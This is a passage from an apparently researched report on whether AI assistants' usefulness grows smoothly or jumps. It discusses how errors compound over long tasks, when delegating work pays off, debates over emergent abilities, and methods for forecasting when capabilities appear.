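Suppose an assistant starts 80% confident that the analyst wants her table for a presentation and 20% confident that she is investigating lost customers. She has just opened the cancellation records, which she would do 10% of the time if she were preparing a presentation and 90% of the time if she were investigating. If her request is equally likely either way, the assistant's confidence that she is investigating should rise to 69%. It now has good reason to mention that a table by region won't help with that. She could also inspect and correct this estimate, which is hard to do with a belief spread across billions of weights.

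Small systems of this kind exist. WatChat explains surprising results to programmers by working out which misconception would have led them to expect something else. CLIPS infers a person's goal, such as making a pizza, from their actions and instructions, and helps with the parts they haven't mentioned. But CLIPS also uses a language model, to estimate how likely someone with a particular goal would be to give a particular instruction. If explicit models work alongside language models, developers can add them to existing assistants a piece at a time. A file of notes about a user's preferences is already a crude explicit model of that person. So even if partnership needs a different kind of system, that system could arrive gradually.

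The evidence that scaling won't be enough is also becoming dated. Collins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that trivial changes to puzzles about other people's beliefs made language models fail, but developers have released several generations of models since. More recently, Asawa and colleagues found that 2026 systems often kept early, mistaken beliefs about their surroundings even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. A system that kept explicit probabilities should revise such beliefs. But better training may also fix this failure, so it is only weak evidence for a difference in kind.

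### What would count against a threshold

Defenders of a threshold can always name another missing faculty when the last one arrives without a jump, so a fair test has to name the faculty and the measure in advance. For continual learning, suppose the best gain from experience rises from 25% to 40% to 55% over successive generations of models, while people hand over a little more work each time. That would count heavily against the missing-faculty argument, as would assistants that become good partners while their weights stay frozen between releases. A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise in both the gain from experience and the amount of work people hand over would support the argument.

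One test of Aschenbrenner's argument is how much firms gain before they can hire anything like a drop-in worker. If they get most of the value from assistants that still need supervision and new procedures, a sudden jump can add little. The difference-in-kind argument would be seriously weakened if an ordinary language model, with no separate model of its user, could keep track of a person's changing aims and mistaken beliefs through weeks of joint work, including in situations unlike any in its training.

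## The case that steady improvement makes usefulness jump

A third view, which combines parts of the other two, holds that ability rises smoothly but the amount of work a person can hand over rises sharply, as it did for the magazine editor after a single update. The argument rests on how errors build up over a long job and on when a job is worth handing over.

### How errors compound

Suppose the analyst's investigation takes 100 steps, such as opening a file or joining two tables, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If an assistant gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake on one step makes no difference to the others, it completes *n* steps with probability $p^n$. To find the longest job it can do at a success rate *s*, set $p^n$ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

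$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success on each step | Longest job at 50% success | Longest job at 80% success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 steps | 11 steps | 13% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job an assistant can do. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy per step halves the error rate, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

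Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. An assistant that gets each step right 50% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a one-step job. To have the same chance with jobs of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, it needs accuracy per step of 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, even though each one doubles the length of the job.

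Compounding doesn't produce an overnight change, though. Raising the chance of completing the 100-step job from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate per step from about 2.3% to 0.1%, which is between four and five halvings. If errors halve every seven months, in line with the trend METR first reported for time horizons, this takes about two and a half years. That is fast, but it doesn't fully explain the editor's sudden switch.

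### Testing the rule

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a simple plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge and no decisions about what to do next.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though the smaller ones had little room to improve on the first step.

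Accuracy per step fell as the job went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the researchers rewrote a conversation's history to include more wrong totals, the models did worse at turn 100, so one error made the next more likely. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3, which wrote out their working, were unaffected even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

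In another test, the researchers gave models all the words at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the compounding rule holds, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Claude-4 Sonnet about 99.95%, a tiny difference that let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

Adding up numbers from a list is purely a tool's work, because the researchers specified the whole plan. Sinha and colleagues call progress on this task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A model also gets no credit on their measure for correcting its own mistakes.

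Self-correction could greatly increase the length of the jobs an assistant can finish. Suppose an assistant gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do any damage. Its effective success rate is 99.9%, so the length of job it can finish half the time grows from about 69 steps to 693. Noticing one's own mistakes could be the kind of missing faculty that defenders of a real threshold have in mind, but it can also improve gradually. Going from repairing 80% of mistakes to repairing 90% would halve the errors that remain.

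Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, replaced steps with minutes of human work. He proposed that an AI agent (a model that works through a task over many steps) has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% time horizon,

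$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

so the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord judged that his curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, which has an extra adjustable parameter, but he didn't run a formal test.

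People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes. Ord also notes that mixing people of different abilities would produce the same pattern, even if each had a constant failure rate.

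Ord changed his mind about AI agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A more flexible curve fit METR's data better for every model, and it implied that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Compared with the half-life prediction, agents would then do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Ord also warned that two curves can fit the data about equally well and still give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Anyone who needs 99% reliability therefore can't learn much from a 50% horizon.

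*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the revision doesn't follow from the data either. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than others. Among long tasks, agents will mostly succeed at the ones with low failure rates. The average success rate will then fall more slowly with task length than a half-life predicts, as if agents became more reliable partway through.

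Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. On a chart where each step to the right doubles the task length, the curve for two successes should sit one step to the left of the curve for one. For the leading models, the typical gap was about 0.4 steps in METR's older data and about 0.5 in its newer data. This suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revision.

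Zhao cautions that the gap could also be small because how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In the newer data, when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, the evidence for a rising failure rate was inconclusive for all ten leading models.

The pattern of repeated runs matters more for someone deciding what to delegate. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Failure therefore depends heavily on the particular task, so trying again helps less than the compounding rule implies. But a user can learn which jobs an assistant does reliably. She may hand over one job entirely but never another of the same length, and her total use will grow as more jobs become reliable.

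### When handing over pays

Even an assistant that often fails may be worth using. Suppose a job takes the analyst time *T* to do alone and time *c* to brief an assistant and check its answer. If the answer is wrong, she notices and does the whole job herself. On average, handing the job over takes her $c+(1-p)T$, where *p* is the assistant's chance of success on the whole job. This is less than *T* when

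$$p>\frac{c}{T}$$

The ratio on the right is her break-even reliability. If the job takes 60 minutes, and briefing and checking take 25, the ratio is 25/60, or about 42%.

| Assistant's success rate | Her average time | Compared with doing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67 minutes | 7 minutes lost |
| 42% | 60 minutes | No difference |
| 50% | 55 minutes | 5 minutes saved |
| 90% | 31 minutes | 29 minutes saved |

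If she always takes the faster option, she does all of these jobs herself when the assistant succeeds 41% of the time and hands them all over when it succeeds 43% of the time. Under Ord's half-life model, she would switch when the assistant's 50% horizon for this kind of work reached about 48 minutes.

But she would save less than a minute per job at first. Although the share of jobs she hands over jumps, the time she saves grows smoothly from zero. The benefit jumps noticeably only if something delays the switch. Suppose she won't change her habits to save less than 15 minutes per job. She then waits until the assistant reaches 67%, and immediately saves 15 minutes per job.

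Partnership usually has a higher break-even than tool work, because its output takes longer to judge. To check the suggestion that contract age explains her losses, the analyst may have to regroup the customers herself. If that takes 50 of the 60 minutes she would have needed to find the explanation alone, the assistant has to be right 83% of the time. A clearer explanation that cut her checking time to 25 minutes would bring the break-even back down to 42%, even if the assistant was right no more often. Being easy to understand, one of Collins and colleagues' criteria for a partner, therefore also affects when handing work over starts to save time.

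The formula also holds only if she catches every failure. Suppose she misses one in five and loses ten hours later to each one she misses. She then loses an average of 168 minutes per failure instead of 60, and her break-even rises from 42% to 79%. She could check more carefully, but that would increase *c*. Missed failures are a particular problem for partnership, because a plausible but mistaken suggestion is harder to spot than a badly formatted table.

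The threshold can also disappear if a failed attempt still leaves her with half the work done. Handing the job over then takes at most 55 minutes, so it saves her time even if the assistant never gets the whole job right. Sharp thresholds are therefore more likely where a partly correct answer is worthless.

A profession will change more gradually than one person if its members have different break-evens. Suppose 1,000 analysts have break-evens spread evenly between 10% and 90%, and the assistant's reliability rises by five percentage points every six months. About 60 analysts will switch in each six-month period, so total use will rise in almost a straight line. If all their break-evens instead lie between 40% and 45%, all 1,000 will switch within six months of each other.

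Break-even points might bunch together because people do similar work with the same product, and an update can lower everyone's checking time at once, for example by adding automatic tests. Programming is a plausible case, and this bunching may be what the programmer Simon Willison noticed when he described models tipping over an "invisible capability line". But most people do many different tasks. The analyst may hand her monthly summaries to AI two years before she hands over a forecast, so even her own use could grow gradually.

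### When tasks depend on one another

Some economists find sharp changes in how work is organized even when AI improves smoothly, because one task affects the value of others. *O-ring* models describe jobs in which one bad part can ruin the whole. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives as examples a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works. It traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer.

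*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply to determine output. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that decisions about automation are all-or-nothing for each task, and that several tasks may be worth automating together even if none is worth automating alone.

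An invented example shows why freeing up time matters. Suppose the analyst has ten hours for research and writing, the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of her report is the product of the two. Spending five hours on each gives 25. If an assistant does the research at quality *q*, she can spend all ten hours writing, and the report is worth 10*q*. She should hand over the research once *q* passes 2.5, which is half the quality she reached in five hours. Her research time then drops from five hours to zero, though the report's value is still about 25 when she switches.

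Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the order in which people do things. In their model, a firm can give AI several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final result. The AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes. If checking takes time *c* and the steps succeed with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and so on, the average human time is

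$$\frac{c}{q_1q_2\cdots q_n}$$

For a single step, this is less than the manual time *T* when the success rate exceeds *c*/*T*, the same break-even as before.

Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but saves a person from doing or checking that step separately. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps. The first takes a person 6 minutes and is hard for AI. The second takes a person 8 minutes, or 4 to check, and is easy for AI. (The paper doesn't specify a unit, so minutes are just for illustration.) As an index of AI quality rises from 0 to 1, the best arrangement changes twice:

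- Below 0.5, a person does both steps.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person does the hard one.
- Above about 0.92, AI does both, and a person checks only the final result.

At the second switch, AI gets the hard step right only about 42% of the time. If the firm had to check that step separately, it would wait until AI reached 58%. The firm gives AI the step earlier because doing it by hand would break the chain.

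Human time falls from 14 minutes to about 10.3 as quality rises from 0.5 to the second switch, and then to 4 as quality reaches 1. On average, each extra point of quality saves nearly ten times as much human time after the switch as before it. Human time doesn't drop suddenly at the switch itself, but it starts to fall faster. Usefulness therefore grows faster even though the AI's ability keeps improving at the same pace.

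The order of the steps can matter as much as how good AI is at them. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the firm uses no AI at all. If the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, the firm gives both to AI, and total human time falls from 28 minutes to about 24. An assistant could therefore seem useless in one office and valuable in another where people do the same tasks in a different order.

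Demirer and colleagues compared these ideas with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, sorted by occupational task. Tasks that people gave to AI were next to one another in workflows more often than chance would explain. Among similar tasks, those whose neighbours went to AI were also more likely to go to AI themselves. One set of workflows came from practitioners' descriptions, and a language model ordered the tasks in the other. The findings fit the theoretical model, but they don't show that firms switch abruptly as AI improves, because that would require following the same workflows over time.

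The model also assumes that a person catches every failure at the end of the chain and that checking takes no longer when AI has done more of the work. Both assumptions are doubtful for an investigation like the analyst's. If the assistant chose the data, cleaned it and wrote the report, she can't find a misread column just by reading the report. And if the assistant fails at the same step every time, repeating the chain won't help. Both problems would delay the switch to longer chains and in some jobs prevent it.

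### What the three views predict

Any of the three views can explain why a user remembers one update as a turning point, but they differ in what else we should find around that date.

| Evidence | Gradual trend | Real threshold | Smooth ability, sudden usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Earlier models have weaker versions of each skill | Scores for the missing faculty stay near zero, then climb steeply | Accuracy on single steps rises smoothly, while success on long tasks climbs steeply |
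| Trends in ability | No sharp break | A jump in level or a change of pace when the faculty arrives | No break when users report a change |
| Working practice | Most people hand over a little more each year | Many kinds of work change together, including work that is hard to check | People hand over particular jobs quickly, starting with those that are easy to check |
| Forecasts | Past trends predict both ability and use | Past trends fail when the faculty arrives | Past trends predict ability but miss when habits change |

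Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. Scoring the individual steps as well can help distinguish a new faculty from small gains compounding across steps. If the steps improve smoothly, a sudden rise in completed tasks is weak evidence for a new faculty.

Trends in ability can be evidence for or against a real threshold, but they can't be used to distinguish between the other two views, because ability rises without a break under both. A break in the trend just as users reported a change would support a real threshold, unless a change in the tests caused the break. If there was no break, the next step would be to study how individual people's habits changed.

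Total use won't settle that question, since it can rise smoothly while each person switches suddenly. Researchers would need to follow the same people and record which jobs they hand over and how long checking takes. If most people took only a few weeks to go from doing a particular job themselves to delegating it, and those with the lowest break-evens switched first, that would support the third view. A slow increase in delegation within each job would support the gradual view. If people suddenly began handing over work that was still hard to check, a new faculty would be a better explanation.

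Forecasts offer a stricter test of the third view, because a forecaster can measure *T* and *c* for a job in advance and calculate its break-even reliability. Break-even reliability wouldn't explain the timing for that job if people handed it over long before assistants reached that level, or if they still did it themselves after assistants had comfortably passed it.

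## Whether single skills appear suddenly, and whether that can be predicted

Since 2022, AI researchers have called a skill *emergent* if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller models' scores gave no hint of it. If language models do acquire skills this way, an ability they now lack could appear without warning. But the jump may come from how people score the tests, in which case finer scoring could have shown the skill improving gradually. Much of the evidence dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns models that developers have since replaced. We can learn little from it about what AI can do now, but it is still useful for understanding how skills develop.

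### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples from several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Most of the tests used *few-shot prompting*, in which the tester puts a few worked examples in the prompt and asks the model to do the next one, without training it further.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much computing power. Other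 skills that today's models seem to lack by design might also appear with more computing power.

The size at which a skill appears also depends on how a model is designed and trained. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow written instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. With the training methods of 2020, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to beat chance on MMLU, but a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later outscored it, thanks to more and better training data.

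### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring. Under *exact-match* scoring, an answer earns a point only if every token is right, so the compounding rule for long jobs also applies to the tokens of a single answer. If errors are independent, the results for a five-token answer are:

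| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

Between the second row and the last, the model gets less than one more token right per answer, yet its exact-match score nearly triples. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. If a model's confidence in the right answer to a two-option question rises from 49% to 51%, its score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the square of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

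Short tests make the problem worse. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a weak skill looks like no skill. Testing too few large models can also hide a gradual rise. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If each answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would have been about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and about 13 per doubling between the last two. The exact-match score jumped most between the two models furthest apart in size, and the rise in accuracy per digit may not have sped up at all.

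Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it. With exact-match scoring and many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the compounding rule predicts.

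They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps mostly didn't show up under the other rules, which suggests the 92% doesn't just reflect how common those two rules are. For LaMDA, another Google model family, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched from multiple-choice scoring to Brier scores.

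Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper concludes more cautiously that emergent abilities "may not be" a fundamental property of scaling. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't tell from this how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

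The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters to a user. If the analyst asks how many customers left in March, an answer with four of its five digits correct is no use to her. So although Schaeffer and colleagues' results are evidence against a sudden change in the model, at least on these tasks, its usefulness could still change suddenly.

### Thresholds that survive finer scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that remained under better scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's results on 12 tests with its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

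On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school-level word problems.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option. It stayed flat until the same point, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the threshold. Brier scores did improve earlier, but the researchers point out that this doesn't always mean a model is doing better. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, which is twice as good, but it is no better at identifying the answer. LaMDA's smooth Brier scores may partly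 reflect this effect. The researchers didn't check probabilities on the word problems, which they scored by exact match.

Scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, so in this report's terms, Du and colleagues found a change of pace in each skill, not a jump in level. The start of the climb is still hard to predict from earlier scores, which stay flat at chance. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same data in the same way, since loss depends on the text a model has to predict.

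The new skill may also have been just the ability to answer in multiple-choice format, which other researchers have linked to the rise on MMLU. Before learning this, a model might know the material but fail to give a valid answer. But format can't fully explain the results from Du and colleagues, who found that the same models improved steadily on a reading test with a very similar format. They suspect that the four tests with a threshold were harder.

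### Same training, different skills

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the *random seed*, which determines a model's starting values and the order in which it sees its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

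At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew. But the results for a single seed could jump suddenly between sizes or follow an almost straight line, depending on the seed.

This could mislead a developer who trains only one model at each size. Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. There is a 23% chance that the two smaller models fail to learn it and the two larger ones succeed, which would look like a clean threshold. There is also a 16% chance that the second model learns the skill and the third doesn't.

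The runs still formed two groups when the researchers used a continuous score, each model's highest loss on any token in each answer. This is evidence against the claim that jumps are only a product of scoring, and against the idea that a skill arrives at one particular size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, no model with fewer than three layers learned the general method, but most runs didn't succeed until the models were well above that minimum.

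Training hundreds of large language models would cost far too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, an open model family released in 2024, reset its final layers to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each combination of model size and share of exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the 500-million-parameter models failed to give valid answers. With 10%, some still scored near zero, while others reached the 25% expected from guessing or did better. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. Models three times as large all reached that level with only 10%.

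Much of the difference between the successful runs and the others was again the ability to answer in the right format, though some successful runs also recovered part of the model's knowledge. Retraining a damaged model isn't the same as training one from scratch, so we can't tell how much luck affects the skills of a leading assistant. If luck matters for those skills too, the best possible forecast would be a probability that the next model learns a given skill.

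### Abrupt changes during training

Some changes inside a model are sudden even when measured on a continuous scale. The best-known example is the *induction head*, a mechanism that helps a model continue patterns in its prompt. If "Mrs Okafor" appears in a document and "Mrs" then appears again, the mechanism finds the earlier "Mrs" and predicts "Okafor". It needs at least two parts of the network, in different layers, to work together.

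*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in 2022 and found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as induction heads formed. The models' measured benefit from context rose from below 0.15 *nats*, the unit of loss, to about 0.4. A benefit of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability a model gives to the right token by about 1.5, on average.

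All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this sudden change, because loss is a continuous measure. But users would never see such a change, because it happens so early in training that the models they use already have the skill. Du and colleagues trained their larger models on up to 3 trillion tokens, so if induction heads formed after the same number of tokens there, they were in place within the first 0.2% of training.

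The more recent *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) looked for a similar change in a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Over five runs, the model's loss fell smoothly, but its vocabulary changed more sharply. The number of different non-words it produced peaked around step 250 and then collapsed, while the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. Hong and Hong call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water turning to steam.

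This is weak evidence. The model is very small, and the vocabulary kept growing quickly until about step 400, so the change wasn't especially abrupt. Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous, but they count a word as correct only if every letter is right, which is again exact-match scoring. A model that steadily improved at predicting letters would also start producing whole words rather quickly.

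In other recent work, Krakauer and colleagues object that AI researchers use "emergence" for any surprising jump in a score. In the study of complex systems, something is emergent if a new, simpler description captures how the system behaves. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by its pressure and flow, without following each molecule. They would therefore call an ability emergent only if a model had formed new, compressed internal representations that made the ability possible. Such representations could develop gradually, and a score could jump even if the model had formed none.

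On this definition, researchers have to look inside a model to show that it has changed in kind, because a test score isn't enough. That seems right, and looking inside would also help test the claim that a thinking partner needs a different kind of system. But the analyst still wouldn't know whether her next assistant will be much better than her current one.

The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that these abilities really are emergent, and that disputes about scoring and loss thresholds miss the point. Neural networks are so sensitive that changing one starting value by a ten-billionth can affect the result as much as changing all of them. He concludes that predicting when a network will acquire an ability is practically impossible. But the average of many runs can be predictable even when individual runs are not, as with coin tosses. In Zhao and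 colleagues' experiments, the share of successful runs mostly rose smoothly, although nobody could have predicted which runs would succeed.

### Predicting a skill before it appears

Once models have begun to improve at a task, extending the trend often predicts later performance well. Prediction is harder when every existing model still does no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. It uses *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuning lets weaker models show a skill that would otherwise appear only in stronger ones, and that with more examples, the skill appears in even weaker models.

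They describe the skill's first appearance with a line that is flat and then rises:

$$\text{score}=A\,\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

Here *L* is the model's loss, *B* is the score at chance, and *A* is how steeply the score climbs once the loss falls below *E*, the point of emergence. The researchers fine-tuned models on different amounts of data, *D*, and fitted a curve to show how that point moves:

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

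The values of *k*, α and *C* come from the data. The last step is to extend the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose a developer's best model has a loss of 2.25 and can't do a task from a prompt. After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, models can do it once their loss is below 2.5. With 1,000 examples, they need a loss below 2.4, and with 125, below 2.3. Each eightfold cut in the data lowers the required loss by 0.1, so a model given two examples in a prompt should need a loss of about 2.1. Loss falls predictably as developers use more computing power, so the developer can estimate how much more computing power it would take to reach 2.1.

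Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, including MMLU and the school-level word problems, using open models with up to 13 billion parameters. When they fitted the curve to models still at chance, the best estimate was within 0.1 nats of the point where the skill actually appeared on every test. In some cases, the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computing power needed for the skill to appear.

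A fourfold lead in computing power is short. GPT-3's two largest versions, with 13 and 175 billion parameters, differed in computing power by a factor of about 13, so a skill could have appeared between them without this method predicting it from the smaller one. Snell and colleagues also already knew that larger models could do all four tasks. Forecasting is harder when nobody knows whether a skill will ever appear, and someone must first think of the skill and collect examples of it. The researchers also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test, as a step towards predicting more complex abilities.

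A second approach measures success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. Hu and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, PassUntil, in which the model keeps trying a task until it succeeds. If it takes 10,000 attempts on average, its success rate is about 0.01%. Suppose the rate rises to 0.1% in the next model and 1% in the one after. All three models would probably score zero on a 20-question test. But the measured rates are rising tenfold each time, and if that continues, the next model will succeed about 10% of the time.

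In Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic tests, small models that seemed unable to do a task occasionally succeeded, which suggests why giving a model many attempts can reveal a trend. The method needs a quick and reliable way to check answers, because it produces thousands of failures to mark. It also fails on multiple-choice questions, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If a model is below the minimum size for a skill, as Zhao and colleagues' two-layer models were, no number of attempts will reveal a trend.

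Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed *observational scaling laws*, which take little compute because they require no new training. They rely on correlations between scores on different tests across many published model families, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. If a new skill tends to follow general ability, a forecaster can estimate how capable a model must be to have it. The method can use models from many companies, but it relies on differences between existing models, so it offers little basis for a forecast when they all score at chance. It would also fail to predict a skill that depends on a training method none of those models used.

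Researchers can forecast much further ahead if they ask an easier question, such as which training text will produce the best large model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a set of models in 14 sizes trained on 25 collections of text to test whether small models could be used to predict this. With continuous scores, small models that used a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power made results on five tests, including MMLU and two programming tests, over 80% predictable. This helps developers choose training data, but those who know which of two future models will be better at programming still don't know when either will be good enough to use.

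*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (September 2026) makes the boldest recent claim. According to its title, it offers forecasts for individual seeds, with error ranges and a preregistered blind test. If such forecasts hold up in large models, developers could find out partway through training whether a particular run was about to learn a skill. That would solve much of the problem Zhao and colleagues raised. But the warning might come only weeks or months before a model's release, so it would help a company prepare for a dangerous skill but wouldn't help the analyst predict what assistants will be able to do in two years.

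### The gap between a skill and a partner

All these methods need a skill that someone has named and can score. Tool skills are often easy to name and score. To test a partner's skills, a researcher could write 500 requests like the analyst's, each with a hidden aim and a known flaw in the approach, and ask models to find the flaw. Fine-tuning small models on some of the requests might then show roughly when larger models would find such flaws without special training. That would be a useful forecast of one part of partnership, but it relies on the researcher having already decided what the aim is and which objection is right. In a real investigation, neither the analyst nor the assistant may know these things.

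The studies also mostly vary model size or the amount of training text. Developers now improve assistants in other ways too, such as by training reasoning models with reinforcement learning or adding memory and tools. A loss threshold measured before these changes can't show what they will add. An assistant might start to remember the analyst's earlier corrections because its developer added a notes file, with no change in the underlying model's loss.

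These experiments also don't involve a person. The analyst has to follow the assistant's reasoning and judge when to trust it, and she may get better at this over months of use, even if the model stays the same. A forecast based only on weaker models would not account for that improvement.

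## Whether overall progress changed pace, and how soon such a change shows

When AI gains a particular skill depends partly on luck, but an average over many skills is easier to follow. If that average began to rise faster, partner-like skills would probably arrive sooner than the old trend implied, even if nobody could predict which would come first. There is fairly good evidence that progress sped up in 2024. It may have sped up again from late 2025, but most of the evidence for that isn't public.

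### Four measures, eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures. The first is the ECI, which combines many tests into one score. The second is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, put on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts as an equal step. The third combines several mathematics tests. The fourth comes from WeirdML, a programming test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

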